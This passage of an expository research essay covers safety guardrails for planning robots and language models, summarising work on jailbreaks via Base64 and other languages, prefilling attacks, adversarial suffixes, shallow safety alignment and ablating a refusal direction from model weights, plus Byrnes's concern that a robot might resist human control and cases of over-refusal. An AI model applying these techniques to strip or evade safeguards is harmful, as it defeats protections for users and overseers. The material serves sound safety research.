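The 5 is the task cost that the short route saves, and the 2 is the guardrail cost it adds. Between any two plans, the planner picks the more dangerous one when w times the task cost it saves exceeds λ times the guardrail cost it adds. The choice depends only on the ratio of λ to w, which must be above 2.5 for the robot to take the detour.

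Fixing that ratio at the factory would stop the user's urgency from changing the route, though it leaves open who sets the task cost. It would not protect the child in every kitchen, even if nobody attacks the robot or says anything to it. If someone moves a chair and the detour's task cost rises from 9 to 11, the short route saves 7. With w at 1 and λ at 3, the robot takes the short route because 7 is more than 6.

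The planner does have one advantage over a language model with a KL penalty. A language model samples its answer, so an answer that scores badly keeps a small probability, whereas a planner that finds the true minimum never picks a plan with a higher cost. In the formula from Su and colleagues, this corresponds to shrinking β towards zero, which leaves only the best-scoring answer. But for the same reason, once 5w exceeds 2λ, the robot takes the dangerous route every time.

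### When a finite weight is enough

Designers could try to settle the matter by making λ very large. Mathematicians call a penalty exact when minimizing the weighted sum gives the same plans as enforcing the limit outright. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that a finite weight achieves this under three conditions:

- The problem is convex, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable plans is acceptable and costs no more than the same blend of their costs.
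- At least one plan satisfies the limit with room to spare.
- The weight is greater than the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable task cost falls as designers loosen the limit.

Suppose the robot can also take any route in between, and each unit of guardrail cost it accepts saves 2.5 units of task cost. Let the limit be 1, and let the penalty be λ times the amount by which a route exceeds it. The multiplier is then 2.5w. When w is 1, a λ of 3 is enough, and the robot stops exactly at the limit. When w is 2, the multiplier is 5, so the same λ is too small and the robot takes the short route. A penalty weight that is exact for one request can therefore be too small for the next. According to *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018), engineers tend to use large weights because they are unlikely to know the multiplier in advance.

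The shape of the penalty matters as well. If the robot's penalty grows with the square of the excess, the first small step over the limit costs almost nothing, and the cheapest route has a guardrail cost of

```
1 + 1.25 · w / λ
```

With w at 1 and λ at 3, that comes to about 1.42. With λ at 100 it is 1.0125, still over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that smooth penalties such as squares usually need an infinite weight to be exact. Squared penalties are still popular, and *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) uses them for robots that steer around obstacles. A designer can compensate by setting the limit a little lower than necessary.

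Planning in a real kitchen is not a convex problem, since averaging a route to the left of the child with one to the right can produce a route through the child. *BP-MPC* (2023) extends exact penalties to non-convex planning, but with a weaker conclusion. The penalized and constrained problems share their local minima if the penalty weight is large enough and a condition called calmness holds, which rules out unlimited gains from slightly breaking the limit. A local minimum is a plan that no small change improves, so it may be far from the best plan.

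There is also a bound that needs no convexity. Suppose all the task costs lie within a range M and at least one plan satisfies the limit. If the cheapest plan exceeds the limit by v, its penalty λv cannot be more than wM, or the acceptable plan would have been cheaper. To keep the excess below ε, it is therefore enough that

```
λ ≥ w · M / ε
```

For the kettle robot, M is 5. Keeping the excess under 0.1 requires a λ of 50 at normal urgency and 100 when the user doubles w. If the task cost has no upper bound, or if users can raise w without limit, no finite λ is safe for every request. The argument also holds only if the planner finds the lowest-cost plan, which planners often fail to do.

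Very large weights can make learned behaviour overly cautious and training less stable, according to *CSPO*. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) recommends the smallest sufficient weight, because larger ones make the numerical problem harder to solve and can make a learning agent explore poorly. A planner that searches by gradient descent could have similar trouble if the guardrail's gradient is much larger than the task's.

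### Limits that hold only on average

Much of this theory comes from constrained Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent acts step by step in an uncertain world and maximizes its expected reward, while the expected total of some cost has to stay under a limit d:

```
maximize  E[reward]   subject to   E[cost] ≤ d
```

Because the limit applies to an expectation, the best policy may be a random mixture of other policies, as *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves for a broad class of problems. If the kettle robot has only its two original routes and an average guardrail limit of 1, it can toss a coin before each trip to choose between the short route and the detour, for an average guardrail cost of exactly 1. This lowers its average task cost from 9 to 6.5 but puts the child in danger on about half its trips. *Reinforcement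 Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) studies constraints that must hold at every step, which is the kind of guardrail a robot carrying boiling water needs.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, a method in which one model is trained to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The language model is then trained to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit. Safety therefore has its own score, whereas ordinary preference training combines it with helpfulness in a single reward.

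In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replaced the adjustable weight in this method with a fixed weight, λ. They prove that the average harm exceeds its limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. (If rewards can also be negative, their range is twice R_max, and the simple argument above would give a minimum weight twice as large.) They use a moderate λ and do not calculate R_max, so the theorem may not cover the models they trained. In human comparisons that included jailbreak prompts, raters preferred their model's answers about 60 percent of the time.

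Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety on average, not for each answer. This is a serious weakness against jailbreaks, because a model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a hundred can satisfy a limit on average harm, and an attacker will look for that one prompt. The limit also applies only during training, so nothing checks what the finished model writes.

### What a hard constraint costs

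A hard constraint on each plan removes the trade-off, because w doesn't affect whether a plan's guardrail cost is within the limit. But sometimes no plan satisfies the limit. If the child runs up to the robot and grabs its arm, every possible movement may be too dangerous, and the optimizer then can't return a plan. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes this as a well-known weakness of model predictive control. Disturbances, errors in the model, and errors in estimating the current state can all cause it, and a second controller then needs to take over.

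Engineers usually respond by turning the hard constraint back into a soft penalty. While acceptable plans exist, this need not make the planner trade safety against the task again. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) points out that an exact penalty with a large enough weight then gives the same solution as the hard constraint. When no plan is acceptable, the controller still gets an answer, but that answer balances danger against the task, so the robot might still lean towards the table in an emergency. A planner could avoid this by minimizing the violation first and considering the task only to choose between equally safe plans.

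Some hard limits never cause the problem. A robot can always obey a cap on its own speed, because it controls its own motors. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives the example of limits on how fast a control input may change. The cap on arm movements in V-JEPA 2-AC is similar. But a robot may be unable to keep a minimum distance from a child, because the child can walk towards it.

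For limits of this second kind, the planner must fall back on a safe default action, its counterpart to a refusal. A language model can nearly always refuse, and the words of a refusal seldom hurt anyone directly. But a robot's safe default depends on what it is doing. A robot carrying a boiling kettle, for example, may have to put it down on the nearest counter before stopping.

The default also has to be available before the robot needs it. One way to ensure this is to add a second test to each step of a plan:

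1. Before moving, the planner checks that the next step stays within the guardrail limit.
2. It then checks that the default would still be acceptable from the state where that step ends.
3. If both checks pass, the robot takes the step. If not, it looks for another.
4. If it finds none, it carries out the default that it checked before its previous step.

If the robot starts in a state with an acceptable default and its predictions are correct, it will always have one. Control engineers call the underlying property recursive feasibility, which means that a problem with a solution now will still have one after the next step. *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* (2020) notes that when unexpected changes can be arbitrarily large, recursive feasibility holds only with some probability. Designers can work with a known limit, such as a child's top running speed, but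 the robot must then keep clear of everywhere the child could reach before the robot next looks.

That caution can make the robot useless. Suppose the guardrail cost shrinks with distance from the child but never reaches zero. A limit of zero on that cost would then keep the robot from carrying the kettle anywhere while a child was in the house, even one asleep upstairs. Claude v1.3 made a similar mistake when it refused harmless role play. *Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (2022) gives avoiding overly conservative solutions as one reason to use soft constraints.

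Designers who use a hard constraint therefore still have to weigh usefulness against danger, but they do so when they choose the limit, before any user makes a request. They can also make the default more useful. Yuan and colleagues reward refusals that offer a safe alternative, and a robot carrying a kettle could similarly put it down and ask an adult to move the child.

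## Safety training and safety costs that cover less than the system can do

If a harm leaves a guardrail cost at zero, even the strictest limit on that cost won't prevent it. Trained refusals have a similar weakness, called mismatched generalization, because they may not cover every form of request that the model can carry out.

### Requests that a model can read but has not learned to refuse

Pretraining text comes from much of the public internet, so a model learns computer code, rare languages, spelling games and ways of encoding data as well as ordinary prose. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in plain English.

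Base64 is a standard way to write computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 declined a request in plain English but answered the same request when it was encoded in Base64. Wei and colleagues think that large models learned to follow Base64 instructions in pretraining, while safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural. On GPT-4, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, but doing both worked best by far. They infer that the beginning of an answer also influences whether the model refuses, and that encoding the answer weakens this second safeguard. Unusual output formats and long lists of unrelated requests can also get past a refusal, without disguising anything.

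Giving safety more weight can help when safety competes with other objectives, but it does little when a request doesn't trigger the model's tendency to refuse. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models could make this problem worse, because each new ability brings new kinds of input that safety training has to cover. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

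Those results are from 2023. The 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues suggest that simple gaps have become hard to find in the best-defended services, but they don't show how well the models' own refusals carry over to unusual formats without added filters.

### A small model with a gap built in

Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied the failure under controlled conditions in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (NeurIPS 2024) by training a language model of about three million parameters on an artificial language. They treat a request as an operator applied to an operand, such as "design" applied to "bicycle". Whether the request is dangerous depends on the combination. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is telling the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not.

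In the artificial language, an operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols that follows a set of grammar rules. An operator tells the model to replace each symbol in the string with another, according to a fixed table. Every request contains two operators, which the model applies in turn:

```
output = f2( f1( operand ) )
```

The researchers divided the operands into two groups. Eight of the ten operators were safe with the first group and two were safe with the second; the rest were unsafe. The model first learned the grammar and the tables. In safety training, it then learned to answer unsafe requests with a row of identical null symbols, its version of a refusal, while still carrying out safe ones.

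The researchers created the gap by leaving two more operators out of safety training, although the model had learned to use them. Each had exactly the same table as one of the other ten, so it was a second name for a familiar operation, as a foreign word can be. A failure to refuse it therefore could not come from a difference in meaning.

Jain and colleagues compared supervised tuning and DPO with a third method, unlearning, which raises the probability of the refusal and also directly lowers that of the harmful answer, by minimizing

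```
−log p(refusal | x)  +  γ · log p(harmful answer | x)
```

where γ sets the strength of the second part. These are the results at the higher of two learning rates:

| Training | Unsafe requests: refusal score | Unsafe requests: obedience score | Left-out operators: obedience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 51.6% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 5.0% | 98.5% |

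The refusal and obedience scores for the same requests add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be shares of one set of answers, and comparing obedience scores only with each other is safer. Replacing supervised tuning with unlearning cut the obedience score from 51.6 to 5.0 percent on the requests that training covered, but barely changed it on the left-out operators.

The researchers also imitated competing objectives by pairing an unsafe operator with a safe one. Better training helped much more against this attack. Obedience fell from 88.1 percent after supervised tuning to 27.1 percent after unlearning. But another attack of this type, mixing safe and unsafe operands, still worked at least 97 percent of the time despite better training.

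### What the training changed

Inside the network, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of weights. Let W be one of these matrices before safety training and ΔW the change that safety training makes to it:

```
W_after = W + ΔW
```

Jain and colleagues found that ΔW responds strongly to a few input directions, in which unsafe requests have large components and safe requests have almost none. ΔW's contribution to the layer's output lies mostly in directions that W alone hardly produces. As a result, ΔW barely changes the activations for safe requests but moves those for unsafe requests into a separate cluster, and the model refuses the unsafe requests.

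The researchers measured the separation by taking a request's distance from the average unsafe activation and subtracting its distance from the average safe one. The result is positive when the request is closer to the safe average and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. Stronger training methods pushed the two clusters further apart. Successful jailbreaks, including requests with the left-out operators, landed close to the safe cluster. ΔW had little effect on them, so the model handled them much as it would have before safety training.

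The researchers tested whether ΔW causes refusals by scaling it up, replacing W + ΔW with W + αΔW. With α above 1, the model trained by supervised tuning resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on safe requests. This supports their explanation and suggests that ΔW responded weakly to some jailbreaks rather than not at all.

Safety training also made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests. A tester who alters such a request slightly will therefore usually get another refusal. This could make the model look safer than it is, because an attacker can change the whole form of the request instead.

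Some of these findings also hold for real language models. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. A larger Llama-2 model refused a dangerous request in English but complied with it in Kannada, a language of southern India. In their conference slides, the researchers describe the artificial setting as a way to generate plausible hypotheses and say they verified only some of their claims on Llama. Those models are two or three years old. The artificial experiment is valuable mainly because it cleanly separates ability from refusal, which nobody can do with a model trained on the internet.

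### A cost that does not depend on wording

A hand-written guardrail cost on a physical quantity can't have this gap, because its input isn't a request. For the kettle robot, let d be the predicted distance in metres between the kettle and the child:

```
C_guard = max(0, 1 − d)
```

Suppose someone asks for the kettle in English, and the fastest route passes 0.4 metres from the child, where the guardrail cost is 0.6. If the request comes in Kannada or Base64 and the goal translator translates it correctly, the planner gets the same goal, compares the same routes, and computes 0.6 again. If the goal translator mistranslates it, the robot may plan something useless, but the guardrail cost still applies to that plan. A limit on how hard the robot's arm can press against a person would also apply in both cases.

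However, the formula covers only the kettle's distance from the child, not harm in general. Suppose someone asks the robot to rinse the kitchen floor with the water in the kettle. The kettle never comes within two metres of the child, so the guardrail cost stays at zero while boiling water runs across the tiles towards the child's feet. The guardrail fails even though nobody disguised the request, because the robot can pour the water and the cost covers only carrying the kettle.

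The designers can add a cost that rises as the child gets closer to hot water. Later they may need another for a kettle left at the edge of a table, where the child could pull it down. But they have to think of each danger in advance or learn about it from an accident.

### A cost that has to come from examples

No instrument measures deception, so a guardrail cost against it has to be learned. Suppose designers want to keep LeCun's proposed chatbot from misleading people. They collect answers, ask raters to mark the deceptive ones, and fit a cost to the marks. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the cost depend on only two features of a draft answer:

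```
C_guard = w1 · (false statements) + w2 · (misleading omissions)
```

In the training set, every deceptive answer contains a false statement, and no answer contains a misleading omission. Training can set w1 to about 1, but the examples contain no information about w2. If w2 starts at zero, gradient descent leaves it there, because its feature is always zero and so w2 never affects the loss.

Suppose the chatbot is selling a used car, and a buyer asks whether the brakes are sound. It drafts the true answer "They passed inspection in March" but leaves out that they failed in June. The guardrail cost gives false statements a weight of 1 and misleading omissions a weight of 0. The draft has no false statements and one misleading omission, so its cost is 1 · 0 + 0 · 1 = 0. The buyer hasn't attacked the system, and no one has altered the cost. The mistake is easy to find here because the example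 has only two features, both named. A real network has thousands of unnamed features, and its designers can't simply list the ones that the training examples never varied.

A learned cost can also depend on wording. If it scores the text of an answer and all its examples are in English, it may miss the same deception in Kannada. LeCun's chatbot would score its draft as a list of numbers before turning it into words, which would solve the problem if drafts with the same meaning always got the same numbers. The results of Jain and colleagues give reason to doubt that they would. Each operator left out of safety training did exactly what a covered operator did, yet the model's internal activations still failed to trigger the refusal.

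### The state has to contain the right quantity

Even a hand-written formula needs a value for d, the distance to the child. A sensor on the robot can measure the current distance, but the guardrail cost applies to predicted states, so the planner must be able to read d from the numbers its world model predicts. This can fail for quite simple quantities, such as the direction of the gripper in LeWM.

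In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that under certain conditions an encoder trained only on images recovers the true quantities behind them. LeWM builds on LeJEPA, a method that takes pairs of related images, such as two frames of a video, and trains the encoder to give both nearly the same numbers. The encoder could do this by giving every image the same numbers, so LeJEPA also requires the numbers to follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

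Let s be the N true quantities in a scene, such as positions and angles, and h(s) the state that the encoder computes from an image of that scene. In the theorem, each quantity is Gaussian, independent of the others, and changes between the two images by

```
s' = ρ · s + √(1 − ρ²) · noise
```

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a quantity's values in the two images. LeJEPA then minimizes the average of ‖h(s') − h(s)‖². Klindt and colleagues prove that this average can't go below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches this minimum only if

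```
h(s) = Q · s
```

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder may mix the true quantities, but it can't lose or distort any of them.

The proof splits each number in the state into a part that depends linearly on s, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two images, these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9 and the quadratic part 0.81, so a number made up equally of both has 0.855. The two states are most similar when each number's correlation is as high as possible, so the best encoder produces numbers with only a linear part.

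Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If the quantities are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by adding independent noise, every best encoder is guaranteed to be linear only when the quantities are Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable feature of each quantity still increases with that quantity, but not linearly.

For a guardrail, it matters that the rotation is unknown. Suppose a kitchen has only two relevant quantities, the kettle's distance from the child, d, and its height, k, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A perfect encoder might produce

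```
z1 = (d + k) / √2
z2 = (k − d) / √2
```

Neither z1 nor z2 is the distance, and a limit on z1 alone would let the robot move closer to the child if it also lifted the kettle. The designers can still recover the distance exactly, as (z1 − z2)/√2, and can find this formula from a few images in which they have measured d and k. If they later retrain the encoder, it may learn a different rotation, because all rotations satisfy the training objective equally well. If the new encoder gave z1 = d and z2 = k, the old formula would return (d − k)/√2, and the guardrail would treat lifting the kettle as moving it closer to the child. Keeping the cost function fixed doesn't prevent this, so the designers would have to measure some distances and fit the formula again.

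The paper's planning theorem doesn't directly cover this kind of guardrail. It shows that a planner using the learned state finds the same best plan as one using the true quantities, provided that rotating the state never changes the cost. Such a cost can depend only on the state's length, but a limit on the distance to a child depends on one particular direction in the state.

### The robot-arm test

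Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on 64-by-64-pixel images of a simulated arm with two joints, a shoulder and a wrist. One group of encoders learned from evenly explored positions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution as the theorem requires. Another learned from movements in the dataset of Maes and colleagues, where a trained controller steered the arm towards targets. The researchers then measured how well the joint angles and the encoder's state predicted each other, using R², the share of the variation that a linear prediction explains. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, guessing the average gives 0, and a prediction worse than that gives a negative value.

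| Training data | State predicted from angles | Shoulder predicted from state | Wrist predicted from state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even exploration, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 for both joints together | |
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Goal-directed, 16 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

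The paper's headline result, that R² never exceeded 0.5 with goal-directed data, is for predicting the state from the angles. A guardrail has to predict an angle from the state, and those results were better but very uneven. With consecutive frames, the state contained no usable linear information about the wrist, so a limit on its angle could not have worked. At a spacing of eight frames, the R² for the wrist was 0.78. The angles in the test images had a standard deviation of one radian, so the typical error was √(1 − 0.78) radians, or about 27 degrees. Even an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of about 13 degrees, which a designer would have to allow for in the guardrail's limit.

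Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that several assumptions failed at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Gaussian condition. The controller kept the wrist mostly near two preferred positions, the two joints changed at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned past a half-circle, where the angle's value and the arm's appearance no longer match one to one. In a separate simulation they varied only the shape of the distribution, and recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian.

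The test images also favoured the first group of encoders. Both groups were tested on evenly sampled positions, so the encoders trained on goal-directed data had to read positions they had rarely seen. This is a fair test for a safety cost, since a guardrail matters most in situations that the robot normally avoids. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through near-random exploration. For the kettle robot, that would mean recording the kettle at every distance from the child, including very small ones, so the designers would have to use a simulation, or a doll and cold water.

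The theory also covers imperfect training. If the training loss is above its minimum by δ, and the spread of the encoder's numbers differs from the target by ε, there is a rotation Q for which

```
average ‖h(s) − Q·s‖²  ≤  D + (ε + D)²,    with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))
```

With ρ at 0.9, δ at 0.018 and ε at zero, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. As ρ approaches 1, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the bound becomes useless. Consecutive frames are then so alike that a badly distorted encoder does almost as well in training as a perfect one, which probably contributed to the poor result for the wrist at a spacing of one frame. The bound is also an average over all the situations in the theorem's world, so an encoder can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a child in an unusual place.

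In simulations with eight true quantities, an encoder that produced fewer than eight numbers kept some combinations of the quantities and dropped the rest. Klindt and colleagues leave open which combinations it keeps. A real kitchen may well contain more independent quantities than the 192 numbers in LeWM's state, and the training objective does not favour the quantities that a guardrail needs.

### Byrnes's objection and LeCun's answer

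LeCun's 2022 proposal for planners, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, includes a hard-wired cost module that training can't change. It suggests that this module could make a robot find human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. It also calls for "cost terms that implement safety guardrails" but doesn't specify them, as *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out.

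Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that this omission is the main unsolved problem of the design. He argues that nobody knows how to write a cost that would make a capable planner care about people, and that making the cost immutable doesn't help if it is wrong. He tries to fill in the details himself, though he admits LeCun may have had something else in mind. In his version, raters would watch video from the robot's camera and score whether the people nearby were happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network would learn to predict the scores, and the designers would freeze it and install it as the cost.

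Byrnes's counterexample is a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they thank it repeatedly. A network trained on ordinary scenes might well give this scene excellent scores for joy, company and praise. In LeCun's design, a second network, the critic, learns to predict future costs, and it may also be wrong about situations unlike its past experience. Byrnes adds that the planner's search would tend to find such errors. He also thinks some of the other drives in LeCun's proposal would work against human control. For instance, a robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to stop people from keeping it away from the charger.

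One reader replied that the cost module would take the world model's state as its input rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that this might reduce the first error, but that raters would then have to label numbers whose meaning they can't easily tell. He also asked how a cost could stay fixed while the state it depends on keeps changing as the world model learns. The rotation in the LeJEPA theorem is a simple case of that problem, and for a measurable quantity such as distance, designers can correct it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, another response to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet his objections. (H-JEPA is the architecture's name.)

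LeCun has answered this kind of criticism in interviews, though not in a direct reply to Byrnes, again by saying that engineers will refine guardrails as they refined aircraft. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. On this view, counterexamples like the heroin robot are easy to come up with. He also thinks critics overlook testing, and he compares their scenarios to putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet in 1960 without a test flight. TIME's editors added a note about the trial and error behind aviation's safety record. According to Digital Watch, he expects planners to reach the level of a rat or a cat well before that of a human, which would leave time to make them safe.

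By October 2026, LeCun was also defending fine-tuning, the method he wants to replace. 박 (2026) quotes him in a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, as saying that language models can be fine-tuned not to give dangerous answers. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

His answer works better for hand-written costs than for learned ones. If the kettle comes too close to the child in a test, engineers can see it, measure the distance and correct the cost or the state. But if a learned cost is low for an answer that deceives a buyer, the test looks like a success unless someone checks the brakes. Byrnes thinks the cost is more than one engineering detail among many, and that work on the rest of the architecture should stop until someone has worked out how to write the cost.

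## Refusals that depend on a few tokens or one internal direction

A model that has learned to refuse the right requests can still stop refusing after a small change. Researchers call refusals shallow for two reasons. First, safety training mostly affects the opening words of an answer, so a model that begins without refusing tends to keep answering. Second, removing a single direction from the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) can stop it from refusing. A model can have either weakness without the other.

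### Safety training that fades after the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. They took 330 harmful requests from a collection named HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer y to each. Then they compared a safety-trained model with the base model it came from. At each position k, both models received the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and the researchers computed how much their predictions for the next token differed:

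```
D(k) = KL( p_safe(·|x, y1 … yk−1)  ‖  p_base(·|x, y1 … yk−1) )
```

For Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, both with about seven billion parameters, the difference between the safety-trained model and its base model was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and finishes an answer it has started with probability 0.8, so it gives the whole answer with probability 0.4. If safety training lowers only the probability of starting, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0008, and the model would look very safe in ordinary testing. But if someone supplies the opening, the model still finishes the answer with probability 0.8.

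Qi and colleagues think that both kinds of safety training encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse. In preference training, the reward model scores the language model's own answers, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, hardly any half-finished harmful answers are left to penalize.

The shortcut works because even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues made base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma.

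In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Prefix injection only asks the model to open in a certain way. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its answers, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude allowed it too. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 went on to give a harmful answer 42.1 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0 percent.

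Qi and colleagues explain two other attacks in the same way. The first uses an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that a program has optimized to defeat a refusal. The program usually optimizes only for an agreeable opening to the response, which tends to be enough. The second changes the settings that control random sampling. This makes unusual openings more common, so one of several attempts may begin without a refusal.

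### Training a model to break off

The repair that Qi and colleagues propose is to train on the very examples that people don't write. Each "safety recovery example" contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal, mixed with ordinary requests x' and the model's own earlier answers y', to

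```
minimize   α · average[ −log p(r | x, h1 … hk) ]  +  (1 − α) · average[ −log p(y' | x') ]
```

with α at 0.2. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. These are the shares of HEx-PHI requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
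| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair reduced helpfulness only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the repaired model's win rate was 49.5 percent, down from 51.8 before the repair. The prefilling results are less surprising than they look, since the tests used at most 40 harmful tokens and the training had covered up to 100. The suffix attack, which was not part of the training, still worked about half as often as before. Qi and colleagues warn that an adaptive attack, one designed with their defense in mind, might defeat it.

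Researchers have since found other ways to make safety training affect later tokens in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeats the token-by-token measurement for a method that trains in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, ordinary DPO suppressed the unsafe tokens by an average of 3.3 on the paper's scale, and the staged method suppressed them by 9.0. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

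*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the information needed for a late refusal is present in the model throughout its answer. The method inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at that marker separate harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answer gets longer. The activations at the answer's own words separate them much less clearly. A model may therefore represent its answer as harmful without this affecting the next word.

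### The refusal direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers for every token it processes, and each layer adds to that list. Treated as coordinates, the numbers place the token at a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked where harmful requests lie in this space compared with harmless ones. They ran 128 requests of each kind through a model and subtracted one average from the other:

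```
r = average x over harmful requests  −  average x over harmless requests
```

Here x is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. The researchers looked only at the few fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the user's request. Each combination of layer and position gave a candidate r. They kept the one that controlled refusals best on another 32 requests of each kind while changing the model's other behaviour least.

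Let r̂ be r rescaled to length one. To remove this direction from the model, the researchers subtracted from every x its component along r̂, at all layers and all token positions:

```
x' = x − (r̂ · x) r̂
```

In two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), the component of x along r̂ is 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 · (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves x' = (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r̂ and keeps the part of x perpendicular to r̂ unchanged.

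The experiments covered 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but mostly complied when the direction was removed. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

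The removal can also be permanent. Subtracting the same component from every weight matrix W that adds to x gives a model that can no longer produce the direction:

```
W' = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W
```

This takes no training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. The edited Qwen 72B complied with 78.0 percent of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The edited Llama-2 70B complied with 4.4 percent when its standing safety instructions were in the prompt and 62.9 percent when they weren't. A person who holds the weights can leave those instructions out. For the largest model in each family, scores on three general tests changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

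A prompt can sometimes suppress the direction too. In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found an adversarial suffix that reduced the direction's activation to about its level on a harmless request. The parts of the network that normally contribute most to the direction attended to the suffix instead of the request. The researchers studied one suffix on one model and don't claim that this explains suffixes in general.

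### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper now looks too strong. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions b1, …, bn such that every mixture

```
r = λ1 · b1 + … + λn · bn,   with all λi ≥ 0
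```

also controls refusal. Such a set of mixtures is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the mixtures failed as the dimensions increased.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, another at right angles to it weakened in later layers. They therefore added the stricter condition that removing one direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and still found several directions that controlled refusal. In a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of these together defeated refusals more often than removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.

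Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime and hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests that assume the model has a body. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar. When the researchers removed one direction at a time, most refusals usually survived. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed far more:

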